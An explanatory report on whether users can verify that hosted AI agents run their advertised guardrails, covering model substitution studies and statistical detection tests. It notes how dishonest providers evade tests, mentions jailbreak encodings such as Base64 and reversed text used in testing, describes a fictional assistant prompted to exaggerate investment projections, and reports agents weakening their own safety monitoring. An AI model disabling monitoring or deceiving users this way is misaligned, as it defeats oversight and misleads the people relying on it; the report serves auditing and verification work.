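# Trust in AI agents offered as online services when users cannot see whether safety measures run

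## What does the user of a remote AI agent see, and what stays hidden?

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools and control software so that it can carry out tasks and act on other systems. Some people run an agent on their own computer. Others use one as an online service, such as an assistant on a bank's website or a bot in a messaging app. These online agents run on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer builds and runs the service, and is often a different company from the one that made the language model. The user sends a message and gets a reply. The developer may advertise safety measures, such as a filter against harmful content, a fact checker or a limit on what the agent can do with private data. These measures run on the developer's side of the connection, so the user has to take the developer's word that any of them was on.

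### The parts of an agent and who runs them

The language model plans and produces the text, but it cannot search the web or send an email by itself, so developers surround it with control software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides that software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses the terms differently. There, scaffolding covers what happens before the first message arrives, and the harness covers everything afterwards, including the enforcement of safety rules.

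The control software places the system prompt ahead of the user's question in the text the model reads. This prompt contains the developer's standing instructions on role, tone and forbidden subjects, and users normally never see it. The agent acts through tools, such as a search engine, a database, a command line or a payment service. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies two hazards in using them. A tool call may have effects that nobody can undo, and its result usually goes back to the model without any indication of how far to trust it.

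A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and blocks or changes those that break a rule. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, and others use a second model to predict whether a text is safe. *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for building agents on small language models, can run these checks on the user's input, before and after a tool call, and on the output. The checks at each point run in order and stop at the first denial. A check can also rewrite a text and let it through, so a user may read an edited reply without knowing it.

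Several companies may share these parts between them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, most of which relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI controls both the model and the control software of its ChatGPT Agent. By contrast, HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, runs on OpenAI's models, and the business customer fills in the prompt templates and chooses which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Agent-building platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally supply guardrails as optional modules. A business that advertises an agent with guardrails may therefore be describing another company's code, which the business itself can turn on or off.

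### One request, from question to reply

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people talk to through messaging apps. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, an adapter converts each message into a standard form, a gateway assigns it to the right conversation, and the control software assembles the system prompt before calling the model. The table follows a question sent to such a bot on Telegram, with one guardrail added before the model and another after it.

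| Stage | Who runs it | What the user can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends a question | Messaging platform | The question |
| Adapter and gateway pass it to a conversation | Developer | Nothing |
| Control software adds the system prompt and earlier messages | Developer | Nothing |
| Guardrail checks the input, if it is on | Developer, or a filtering service the developer calls | At most a refusal |
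| Model writes text or requests a tool | Usually a model company | Nothing |
| Tools run and their results return to the model | Developer and outside services | Outside effects, such as a booking |
| Guardrail checks the draft reply, if it is on | Developer, or a filtering service | At most a refusal |
| The reply arrives | Messaging platform | The text and the delay |

Refusals and delays are weak evidence that a guardrail is running. A refusal may come from the guardrail, the system prompt or the model's own training, and the wording may be the same in each case. Delays may reveal more, because some checks are slow. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, timed an open-source fact checker called Loki on ordinary hosting at about 16 seconds per reply on average, compared with about two seconds for writing the reply. An instant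 answer would then look suspicious, but a developer could hide a missing check by adding a pause.

Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, ten gave users a detailed trace of actions and reasoning, and six gave summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. A trace helps users follow what the agent did, but the developer's own software produces it, so a line reading "fact check passed" is still only the developer's claim.

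### The finance assistant and its three claims

Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, the project page for the paper by Jin and colleagues, gives the example of ALICE Finance Copilot, a product from a fictional company called ALICE. The product has badges advertising safety, neutrality and "Fact-checked responses". When a user asks whether to buy ALICE stock, the assistant enthusiastically recommends it, calling it the world's best investment opportunity and citing projected tenfold returns within a year. The user cannot see that the company has turned off the fact checker, or that the system prompt instructs the assistant to act as an ALICE spokesperson and encourage users to invest "even if you need to exaggerate projections".

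The example is crude, and many readers would distrust that reply immediately. But a better-written sales prompt could produce a measured paragraph that makes the same recommendation with two mild reservations, and the user would see the same badges.

A "Fact-checked responses" badge combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a fact checker exists, which published code would show. A stronger claim is that the checker ran on this particular reply in the form the developer described, which requires a record tied to the reply. The badge also suggests that the checker catches false statements often enough to rely on. Showing this requires testing it on statements already known to be true or false. Users need evidence for both of the last two claims, because a checker with excellent test results may be switched off, and one that runs on every reply may still miss an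 inflated forecast.

None of the three means that the agent is safe. Reid and colleagues use "assurance" for the work of checking whether controls do what their owners intend, which concerns the reliability of the controls rather than of the agents. For example, ALICE's assistant could mislead with only true statements by leaving out every unfavourable fact, and a sound fact checker might flag nothing.

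### Why a promised measure may not run

In the ALICE case, the company knows that its fact checker is off and deceives users to profit from the badge. Other developers might lie simply because checks cost money and slow down replies.

An operator can make a false safety claim through negligence or misconfiguration, without any bad intent. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent set up for a single trusted operator may by default run commands on its host machine without asking for approval. The documentation describes this as a deliberate convenience, which may be reasonable for a personal assistant. But if someone later opens the same assistant to the public and calls it supervised, that claim may be false simply because they forgot to tighten the settings.

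A large company can make this kind of mistake too. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's article *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reported from xAI's own posts that the faulty change had been live for 16 hours. Although the fault was in a prompt rather than a guardrail, it shows how a mistake in the hidden part of a service can change what the public receives. Readers could see the offensive posts but had to rely on xAI to explain them.

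A safety measure that the developer has set up properly can still fail during operation. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one such fault in its Azure OpenAI service, which gives developers access to OpenAI's models with a content filter attached. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered. Engineers call this failing open. A system that fails closed would withhold the reply until the filter recovered. In Microsoft's sample response, the developer's program receives the text with the end marker "length", which can also accompany a reply that has passed the filter. Only an extra error entry, "The contents are not filtered", shows that the filter did not run. Microsoft advises developers to look for that entry. The end user learns of the failure only if the developer's program passes the warning on.

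Underhill (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that Microsoft's Copilot Chat had summarised emails marked confidential, although protective labels and data-loss policies were in place. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the emails were in the Sent and Draft folders. The bug was identified on 21 January 2026, and a fix followed in February.

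The reason a safety measure isn't running makes little difference to a user reading a reply, because a lie, an oversight and an outage can all produce the same text. But it does affect what counts as reassurance. A developer's good character offers some protection against lies, but much less against oversights and outages, because the developer may sincerely repeat a claim that is no longer true.

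### The problem in symbols

Jin and colleagues reduce all this to a short formula. Let *x* be the user's question, *A* the developer's private agent, including its system prompt, and *g* a guardrail whose code is public. The developer claims that the reply *r* came about as

*r* = *g*(*x*, *A*)

This means that the guardrail *g* took the question, ran the agent on it, moderated the intermediate steps as well as the output, and produced *r*. A "negligent or malicious" developer may instead return a reply *r′* that the agent produced without *g*, or with an altered version of *g*. The change can be very small. For example, the developer can raise the score at which a filter blocks a text, or delete one category from its list, without changing the guardrail's name or published code.

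The user has a question and a reply and wants to know whether the formula holds for that pair. Jin and colleagues also require *A* to stay private, because developers regard their prompts as proprietary. They do not require the question or the reply to be secret from the developer, who typically carries messages between the user and the agent.

In these terms, ALICE sent its customer an *r′*. If the company turned the fact checker on, the formula would become true, but the sales prompt would still be inside *A*. The formula doesn't measure the quality of *g* or the developer's motives. It also covers only one reply at a time, so knowing that the guardrail ran on Monday's answer doesn't show that it ran on Tuesday's.

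### Bots that answer strangers

A customer of a large bank might fall back on the bank's regulator or reputation. That is harder in decentralised deployment, where many developers run agents across many platforms and no operator or authority is acceptable to all parties. The Telegram bot is a typical case. A hobbyist can take OpenClaw's free code, rent a server, pay for access to a model and offer the bot to anyone who finds it. Telegram carries the messages, the model company processes the text that reaches its model, and the hosting company supplies the server, but none of them vouches for the guardrail by doing so.

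Reid and colleagues call such settings open environments and describe trust between the parties there as "verified or absent". They also note that consumers who run agents like OpenClaw can approve their own use, with no compliance department to slow them down. The party deciding whether to rely on the bot's answer may itself be an agent acting for somebody else. A badge in the bot's profile is poor evidence for either a person or a program, and a program needs evidence it can check automatically.

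Jin writes in *ClawGuard*, an article on the blog of the company Sahara AI, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that an agent's protections are in effect when it generates a response. Jin works for Sahara AI, which is developing a remedy, and so has an interest in people accepting this claim. But the table above supports it, because the user cannot see any of the stages at which a guardrail could act.

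### Hashes and digital signatures

Users can get evidence about a guardrail only through the developer, who may have a motive to alter it. Two standard cryptographic tools make alterations detectable.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or text. The common method SHA-256 turns an input of practically any length into 64 characters, and the same input always gives the same characters. For example, "hello" gives a hash beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash or work back from a hash to its input, though anyone can test a guess by hashing it. A user can therefore compare two copies of a long program by comparing two short strings. Jin and colleagues tested this on their own system, and changing one line of guardrail code produced a mismatch in all ten trials, while changing the reply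 produced one in all 100. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not which file a distant server loaded. ALICE could publish the correct hash of a fact checker that it never starts.

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature with the secret key, and anyone else can check it with the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, one of the older methods, the public key is the pair (3, 33), the secret key is 7, and the hash of the message is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If somebody has changed the message so that its hash is 5, the check fails. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, because an outsider can easily factor 33 into 3 and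 11 and use those factors to work out the secret key.

ChatGPT Agent already uses signatures in this way. It signs each request it sends to a website, and the site can check the signature against a published key to confirm where the request came from. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent that did this among the 30 they studied. The signature identifies the sender but doesn't show whether any guardrail checked the request before it was sent.

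A developer's signed promise has the same limit. If ALICE signs the sentence "a fact checker ran on this reply" with a valid key, the signature proves only that ALICE made the statement. For the signature to be evidence that *g* ran, the key must belong to something that measures the loaded program directly and that ALICE cannot control. Jin and colleagues use a hardware-isolated part of the computer for this.

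## How often are claims about hosted AI services missing or false?

ALICE is fictional, so its case cannot show how common such deception is. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often developers of hosted agents advertise a guardrail that does not run. Researchers have instead counted how much the developers of well-known agents leave undocumented, and tested whether companies that resell language models supply the model they name. Missing claims and false claims need separate counts, because a developer may run excellent guardrails without publishing anything about them, or may publish a detailed claim that is a lie.

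### What developers leave undocumented

The main evidence on missing claims is the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate products and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls without help, change something outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and general-purpose. The product or its developer had to be prominent, for example through a company valuation of at least $1 billion.

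The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations. They then gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, and four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. They ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour. In the index, "None found" means that the researchers found no public information, while "None" means that they confirmed an absence.

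Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. For 135 of these, or 56%, the researchers found no public information. Nine agents had no documented guardrails. Twenty-five had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Agents for businesses had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The products of Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

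The total of 135 slightly overstates how much information about safety measures is missing, because one of the eight fields lists known incidents and another lists scores on capability tests. The incidents field may be blank simply because an agent has never had one. Eight agents had known incidents and nine had published capability scores, so these two fields account for at most 43 of the blanks. At least 92 of the other 180 entries, or about half, are therefore blank.

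The figure closest to the ALICE case is the count of nine agents without documented guardrails. Those nine may have guardrails that their developers never described. For the other 21, the researchers found descriptions of guardrails but did not check that the guardrails were on.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It covered 67 agents as of the end of 2024 and found a public safety policy for 13, internal safety evaluations for five and external ones for six. The two editions used different selection rules and fields, so differences between their percentages don't show a trend.

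Both editions leave out most small operators, and the 2025 rules would exclude a hobbyist's Telegram bot. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) provides some evidence on lesser-known services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and MCP servers are the programs that offer tools through it. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and got 195 of them to run. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 58.8% lacked the optional safety annotations, which can warn, for example, that a tool may delete data. In a hand-picked set of servers, the share was 41.5%. These annotations are not guardrails, but the gap suggests that documentation is missing more often outside lists of prominent products.

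Large companies also publish safety claims without supporting evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed model companies' plans for handling dangerous capabilities. No company supplied proof that its safeguards against misuse would meet its own thresholds. Only OpenAI and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, described any outside verification of those safeguards, and both left it optional.

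### Resold models under the wrong name

The clearest measurements of false claims concern model substitution, where a service runs a different model from the one it advertises without saying so. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a grey market in "shadow APIs". An API is a connection through which one program sends requests to another. Shadow API operators resell access to models such as GPT-5, often to customers in countries where the makers do not offer them, and do not disclose where the answers come from.

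To find these services, the researchers took 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences and identified 92 projects that used language models through an API. Twenty-one of the 92 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that called the same web addresses, and repeated the search until no new addresses appeared. They found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who had not disclosed a verifiable identity.

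Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the services, chosen for popularity, accessibility and range of models. They bought access to eight models from each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). They sent each endpoint a set of probing questions and compared the answers with a database of answers from known models, a method called fingerprinting. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

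| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning stage | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of the same model | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
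| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model | 2 |

In six of the 11 mismatches, the model supplied appeared weaker than the one advertised, which is consistent with the seller saving money. Four others matched a larger or newer model. A customer might welcome that, although one service charged about seven times the official price for what it called Gemini-2.0-flash. The substitution still causes trouble for a developer who has tested an agent's safety on one model and then unknowingly runs it on another.

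False alarms are unlikely to explain the total. In a trial on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But the trial covered only three honest endpoints, and the error rate may differ for other models.

An endpoint could also pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. All three resold services appeared to supply the real Gemini-2.5-flash, but they averaged about 37% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, while the official version scored 83.82%. One question concerned a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that is not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The official version gave the correct answer in all three runs, and the three resold versions gave the same wrong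 answer every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money, but could not confirm this from outside.

Responses to harmful requests also differed. The researchers disguised such requests with known tricks and used another model to score how harmful the replies were. When the requests were written with their characters reversed, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions scored about 0.67. When the requests were encoded in Base64, a standard way of turning data into letters and digits, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller, which is double but a very small difference in absolute terms. The lower Gemini scores do not show that the resellers had added a safeguard, because the scoring depended on replies being valid as well as harmful, and a model with reduced reasoning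 may fail to give a usable answer.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is probabilistic evidence of which model is running but does not prove it, and that a match does not show whether the seller meant to deceive. Their results describe three services between September and December 2025, and the researchers do not extend them to the other 14. The 45.83% is therefore a share of 24 selected endpoints, not an estimate for the whole market.

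Customers had little useful information when choosing a seller. Higher prices were not associated with smaller losses of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest link. The researchers also saw several sellers in the wider market put "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. Such a badge, like ALICE's "Fact-checked responses", gives customers no way to check the claim.

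### Ten commercial gateways

A gateway lets developers use models from several companies through one connection and one bill, so they don't have to manage a separate account with each company. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways with a tool they call GateScope.

They asked each model 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography five times, which gave 275 replies per model. They had already trained a classifier to recognise each model, using replies obtained directly from its maker. The classifier uses features such as whether the answer is right, how many reasoning steps it contains and how the model formats it.

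The classifier recognised 97.09% of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. Nine of the ten gateways offered GPT-5, and the share of their replies recognised as GPT-5 ranged from 13.09% to 97.09%. Four were above 90%, and three were below 50%. All ten offered GPT-4o, and the shares recognised as that model ranged from 46.91% to 95.27%, compared with 98.18% for OpenAI's own service.

The gateway with a share of 13.09% might have substituted another model for some requests, or it might have changed settings or cut text in ways that made genuine replies look unfamiliar. The share therefore does not show that the gateway replaced the model in 87% of cases. Lin and colleagues treat low shares as a sign of possible substitution. The best gateways show that a middleman can pass on a model's replies without visibly changing them.

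The researchers also ran 25-turn conversations, five times each, to test whether the model remembered facts from the beginning. OpenAI's own GPT-4o passed every memory check, but through one gateway the model passed the check at turn 24 in only one of five runs. A weaker model could explain this, and so could a gateway that silently drops the earlier part of a long conversation to save money. The study did not test whether gateways cut anything from the start of the text, where developers often place their safety instructions.

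Bills were more reliable than model names. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied. One overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%. The second of these had a recognition share of 90.18%, while the gateway with the lowest share, 46.91%, billed correctly to the cent. An accurate bill was therefore not evidence of an accurate model name, and there is no obvious reason to expect either to show that a guardrail is running.

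Lin and colleagues read the gateways' documentation, pricing pages and policies and found no disclosure of the practices they were testing for. Like the shadow API study, theirs covers a single period, and it does not name the companies.

### The nearest evidence on false safeguard claims

One study includes false claims about safeguards but does not count them separately. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers with the tools' code. An agent chooses a tool by reading its description and normally cannot see the code.

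They found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. The most common fault, in 35.4% of the cases, was a description of something the code did not do. For example, the description of a tool that submits orders to a financial exchange states that the user must explicitly approve an order before execution, but the code submits the order directly. Another tool is described as running database queries "safely", but it runs any command it receives without checking it.

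Both descriptions advertise a safety measure that does not exist. Most of the 1,907 cases are less serious, and many involve descriptions that are only vague or out of date. A tool described as searching online files also counts as a mismatch if it searches only local ones. On a labelled sample of real tools, 96% of the checking method's warnings were correct. At that rate, several dozen of the 1,907 would be false alarms. About 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the faults.

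Shi and colleagues could make the comparison because they had the code. For a hosted agent, a copy of the code would not be enough, because the server could be running something else. A direct measurement would require internal records from many companies, and companies with something to hide would have less reason to take part.

Such records might also surprise the companies, since a safety measure can lapse without the developer intending it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

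### What regulators have pursued

Enforcement cases do not show how often claims about hosted AI services are missing or false. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing since April 2025, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. In the Air AI case, the FTC (2025) alleged false claims about performance, likely earnings and refunds. The agency also acted against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's.

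The Air AI and DoNotPay complaints concern what a product can do or how much money it will make. No regulator appears to have brought a case against a company for advertising a guardrail on an AI agent and leaving it off. A complaint by the Florida Attorney General against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, comes somewhat closer. It alleges that the company misled users and exploited their data and safety to raise its market value. These accusations are broader than a claim about a particular safeguard.

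The law may already cover a case like ALICE's. On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement on companies that steer their AI systems against what consumers would reasonably expect. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that the legal test for deception covers omissions as well as false statements, if they are material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A hidden instruction to exaggerate a company's prospects seems to meet that test. The proposed statement was open for public comment and could change.

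The shortage of cases is weak evidence that false guardrail claims are rare. Unlike customers who are refused a promised refund, customers who receive a reply that the service didn't fact-check usually don't know that anything is wrong. They are unlikely to complain, so a regulator may never hear of the failure.

### From model names to guardrails

Sellers of models and developers of agents both control a step that customers cannot see, and both can save money by skimping on it. The studies of resold models show that some sellers supply something other than what they advertise, or at least something that behaves very differently. Some agent developers probably do the same with guardrails.

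Substitution can also affect a guardrail. If the guardrail relies on a second model that the developer buys through an unreliable gateway, the guardrail's code may run as promised while a weaker model makes the judgements. The developer would then unknowingly make a false claim about the guardrail's quality. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested models used in guardrails, so how often this happens is unknown.

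The percentages for shadow APIs do not carry over to claims about guardrails. Most operators of shadow APIs are anonymous and break the model companies' terms of service, whereas a bank that offers an assistant has a reputation and a licence to protect. The hobbyist with a Telegram bot is closer to the shadow API operators. The savings also differ, because replacing GPT-5 with a small open model cuts the cost of every request, while switching off a simple word filter saves almost nothing. Skipping a slow check such as the Loki fact checker saves more, so the temptation is greater. If cost is the main motive, false claims should be more common for expensive guardrails than for cheap ones, but nobody has tested this.

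False claims about guardrails are also harder to catch than false claims about which model is running. Every reply carries some trace of the model that wrote it, so a few dozen questions may be enough to raise suspicion. A guardrail that finds nothing wrong usually leaves the reply unchanged, so answers to ordinary questions may carry no trace of it. A filter with a quietly raised threshold is even harder to notice because it would still block the most blatant cases.

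## Can users find out by testing the agent themselves?

Users who doubt a developer's claim can run a black-box test, in which they send the agent questions and study only its replies. Researchers have developed such tests mainly to catch model substitution, and some now detect a swapped model for a few cents. The tests work much less well on guardrails. A user with enough well-chosen questions may catch a guardrail that is always off, but could easily miss one that the developer skips now and then, and no number of good replies proves that the guardrail will check the next reply.

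### How a statistical test works

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same question in different ways, and a single odd reply proves little. The tester has to collect many replies from the service and compare them with a reference sample, a set of replies from a source known to be genuine.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester rejects only if the evidence against it is strong. Here the null hypothesis is that the service is as advertised, so both sets of replies come from the same probability distribution. The tester can err by flagging an honest service (a false alarm) or by passing a dishonest one (a miss). Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then measure the test's power, which is the share of dishonest services it catches.

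Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that much of the later work uses as a yardstick. It estimates a distance between two distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the models to continue them.
2. The tester collects about ten replies per prompt from the reference and ten from the service, each up to 50 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word.
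3. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token. This count is the pair's similarity.
4. The distance is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the service's replies, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.
5. The tester mixes all the replies together, deals them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, many times over. The p-value is the share of these shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one. If it is below 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

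For example, suppose the prompt is "Name a colour". The genuine model answers red three times and blue once, and the service answers blue three times and red once. Half the pairs within each set match, and 6 of the 16 pairs between the sets match, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two sets of four, and 34 of them give a distance of 0.25 or more. The p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49, so the difference could easily be chance. If the genuine model had answered red four times and the service blue four times, only two of the 70 divisions would give so large a distance. The p-value would be about 0.03, and the tester would reject the claim that the two are the same.

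Gao and colleagues tried the test on compressed or watermarked models. Compression, also called quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it is cheaper to run. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. With ten replies per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. Swaps between different models were easier to detect, and the test caught all of them except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

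### Compressed models and partial rerouting

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues made an early systematic study of how a dishonest provider could escape such tests. They first trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of a compressed version, using 10,000 samples from each. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.65% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work by other researchers, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time.

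Standard exams were little help either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its compressed version scored 77.84%.

Asking the model to identify itself also failed. Cai and colleagues asked several models such questions 500 times each. The models gave at most a family name or a developer, and fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression got a correct answer. When the researchers added a system prompt telling three other models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. Asking an agent whether its fact checker is on has the same weakness, because the model may repeat what the developer wrote in its prompt.

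The researchers then tried the MMD test on a provider that served the compressed model for only some requests. When the compressed model wrote 20% of the replies, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it was no more likely to flag this provider than an honest one. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the compressed version.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method could reliably detect model substitution by a determined provider in all cases. Later tests have done better, but mostly when the substitute differs from the advertised model more than a compressed copy does.

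### What later tests achieve

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses ordinary questions from real chats, which a provider cannot easily recognise as a test. For each question, the tester gets one reply from the service and 100 from a genuine copy of the model on their own machine. The tester uses the genuine model to score how unlikely the words in each reply are, then notes where the service's reply ranks among the 100. If the service is genuine, the ranks spread out evenly over many questions, with about a tenth of them in the top tenth. Ranks that bunch together show that the service differs from the genuine model.

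Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of rerouted requests, from none to all. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for heavily compressed (4-bit) models, but only between 0.05 and 0.13 for lightly compressed (8-bit) models. It was highest, between 0.86 and 0.90, for hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. A hidden instruction is therefore detectable when it changes a large share of replies. The test requires a genuine copy of the model, so it works only for models released for anyone to run.

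IRIS, a test that Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) describe in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, needs only a trusted service that sells the genuine model, not a local copy. The tester asks for random digits or strings, because language models are poor at randomness and each has its own biases. A classifier learns these biases from known models. Before sending any requests to the suspect service, the tester also uses the known models to work out how many the test will need. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, using five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter or a colour. Their test takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

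Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and these settings change the text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that still look very unlikely for the advertised model. If a substitute model writes one reply in ten, a few such outliers should remain.

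*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SumMark, a method that requires the provider's cooperation. It was designed for services that show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to the answer. A trusted auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count those words to check which model wrote a summary.

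| Test | Requests per test | What the service did | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | 250 | Used a compressed or watermarked copy for every reply | 77.4% (median) | 5% |
| IRIS (Zhang, Zhang and Qin) | 80 | Sent 30% of requests to another model | 85% on average | 1.7% |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | 200 | Sent 10% of requests to another model | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | 6.9% at most |
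| SumMark (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) | 1 | Had another model write the summary | 97.5% to 100% on average, depending on the subject | 1% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the researchers used different models and different kinds of cheating. The IRIS figure covers 218 of 272 pairs of models and excludes 54 that were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related. API-TAIL almost completely missed one substitute, a version of the advertised model's previous release. On replies of ordinary length, its chance of detecting that substitute never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them rerouted.

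Mei and colleagues also found that some of the older tests' apparent power came from calibrating them against a narrow range of honest services. When they recalibrated the MMD and rank-based tests to tolerate the settings that honest providers use, neither test caught any services that were rerouting 10% of requests in their main comparison on short replies.

SumMark has the best detection rate, but it checks only the summary. A provider could have the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Detection also fell when the researchers rewrote summaries of mathematical reasoning by translating them into a second language and back, to 79% on average and 57% for the hardest pair of models.

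### Why a guardrail is harder to detect than a model

All these tests depend on a difference that shows up in a fair share of replies, but a guardrail may change very few. If a content filter blocks one ordinary request in 1,000, a test with 250 ordinary questions has about a 78% chance of including none that the filter would block. The replies would then look the same with or without the filter. The tester therefore has to send probes, which are questions chosen to provoke a reply that the guardrail should stop.

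Good probes are hard to find. A refusal doesn't show that the filter is on, because the model may have refused due to its own training. A useful probe must be something the agent would answer badly without the guardrail and that the guardrail would catch. There might be many such probes for a finance assistant with a sales prompt like ALICE's, because a question about expected returns would draw out false claims for a fact checker to flag. There might be hardly any for a harmful-content filter around a well-trained model.

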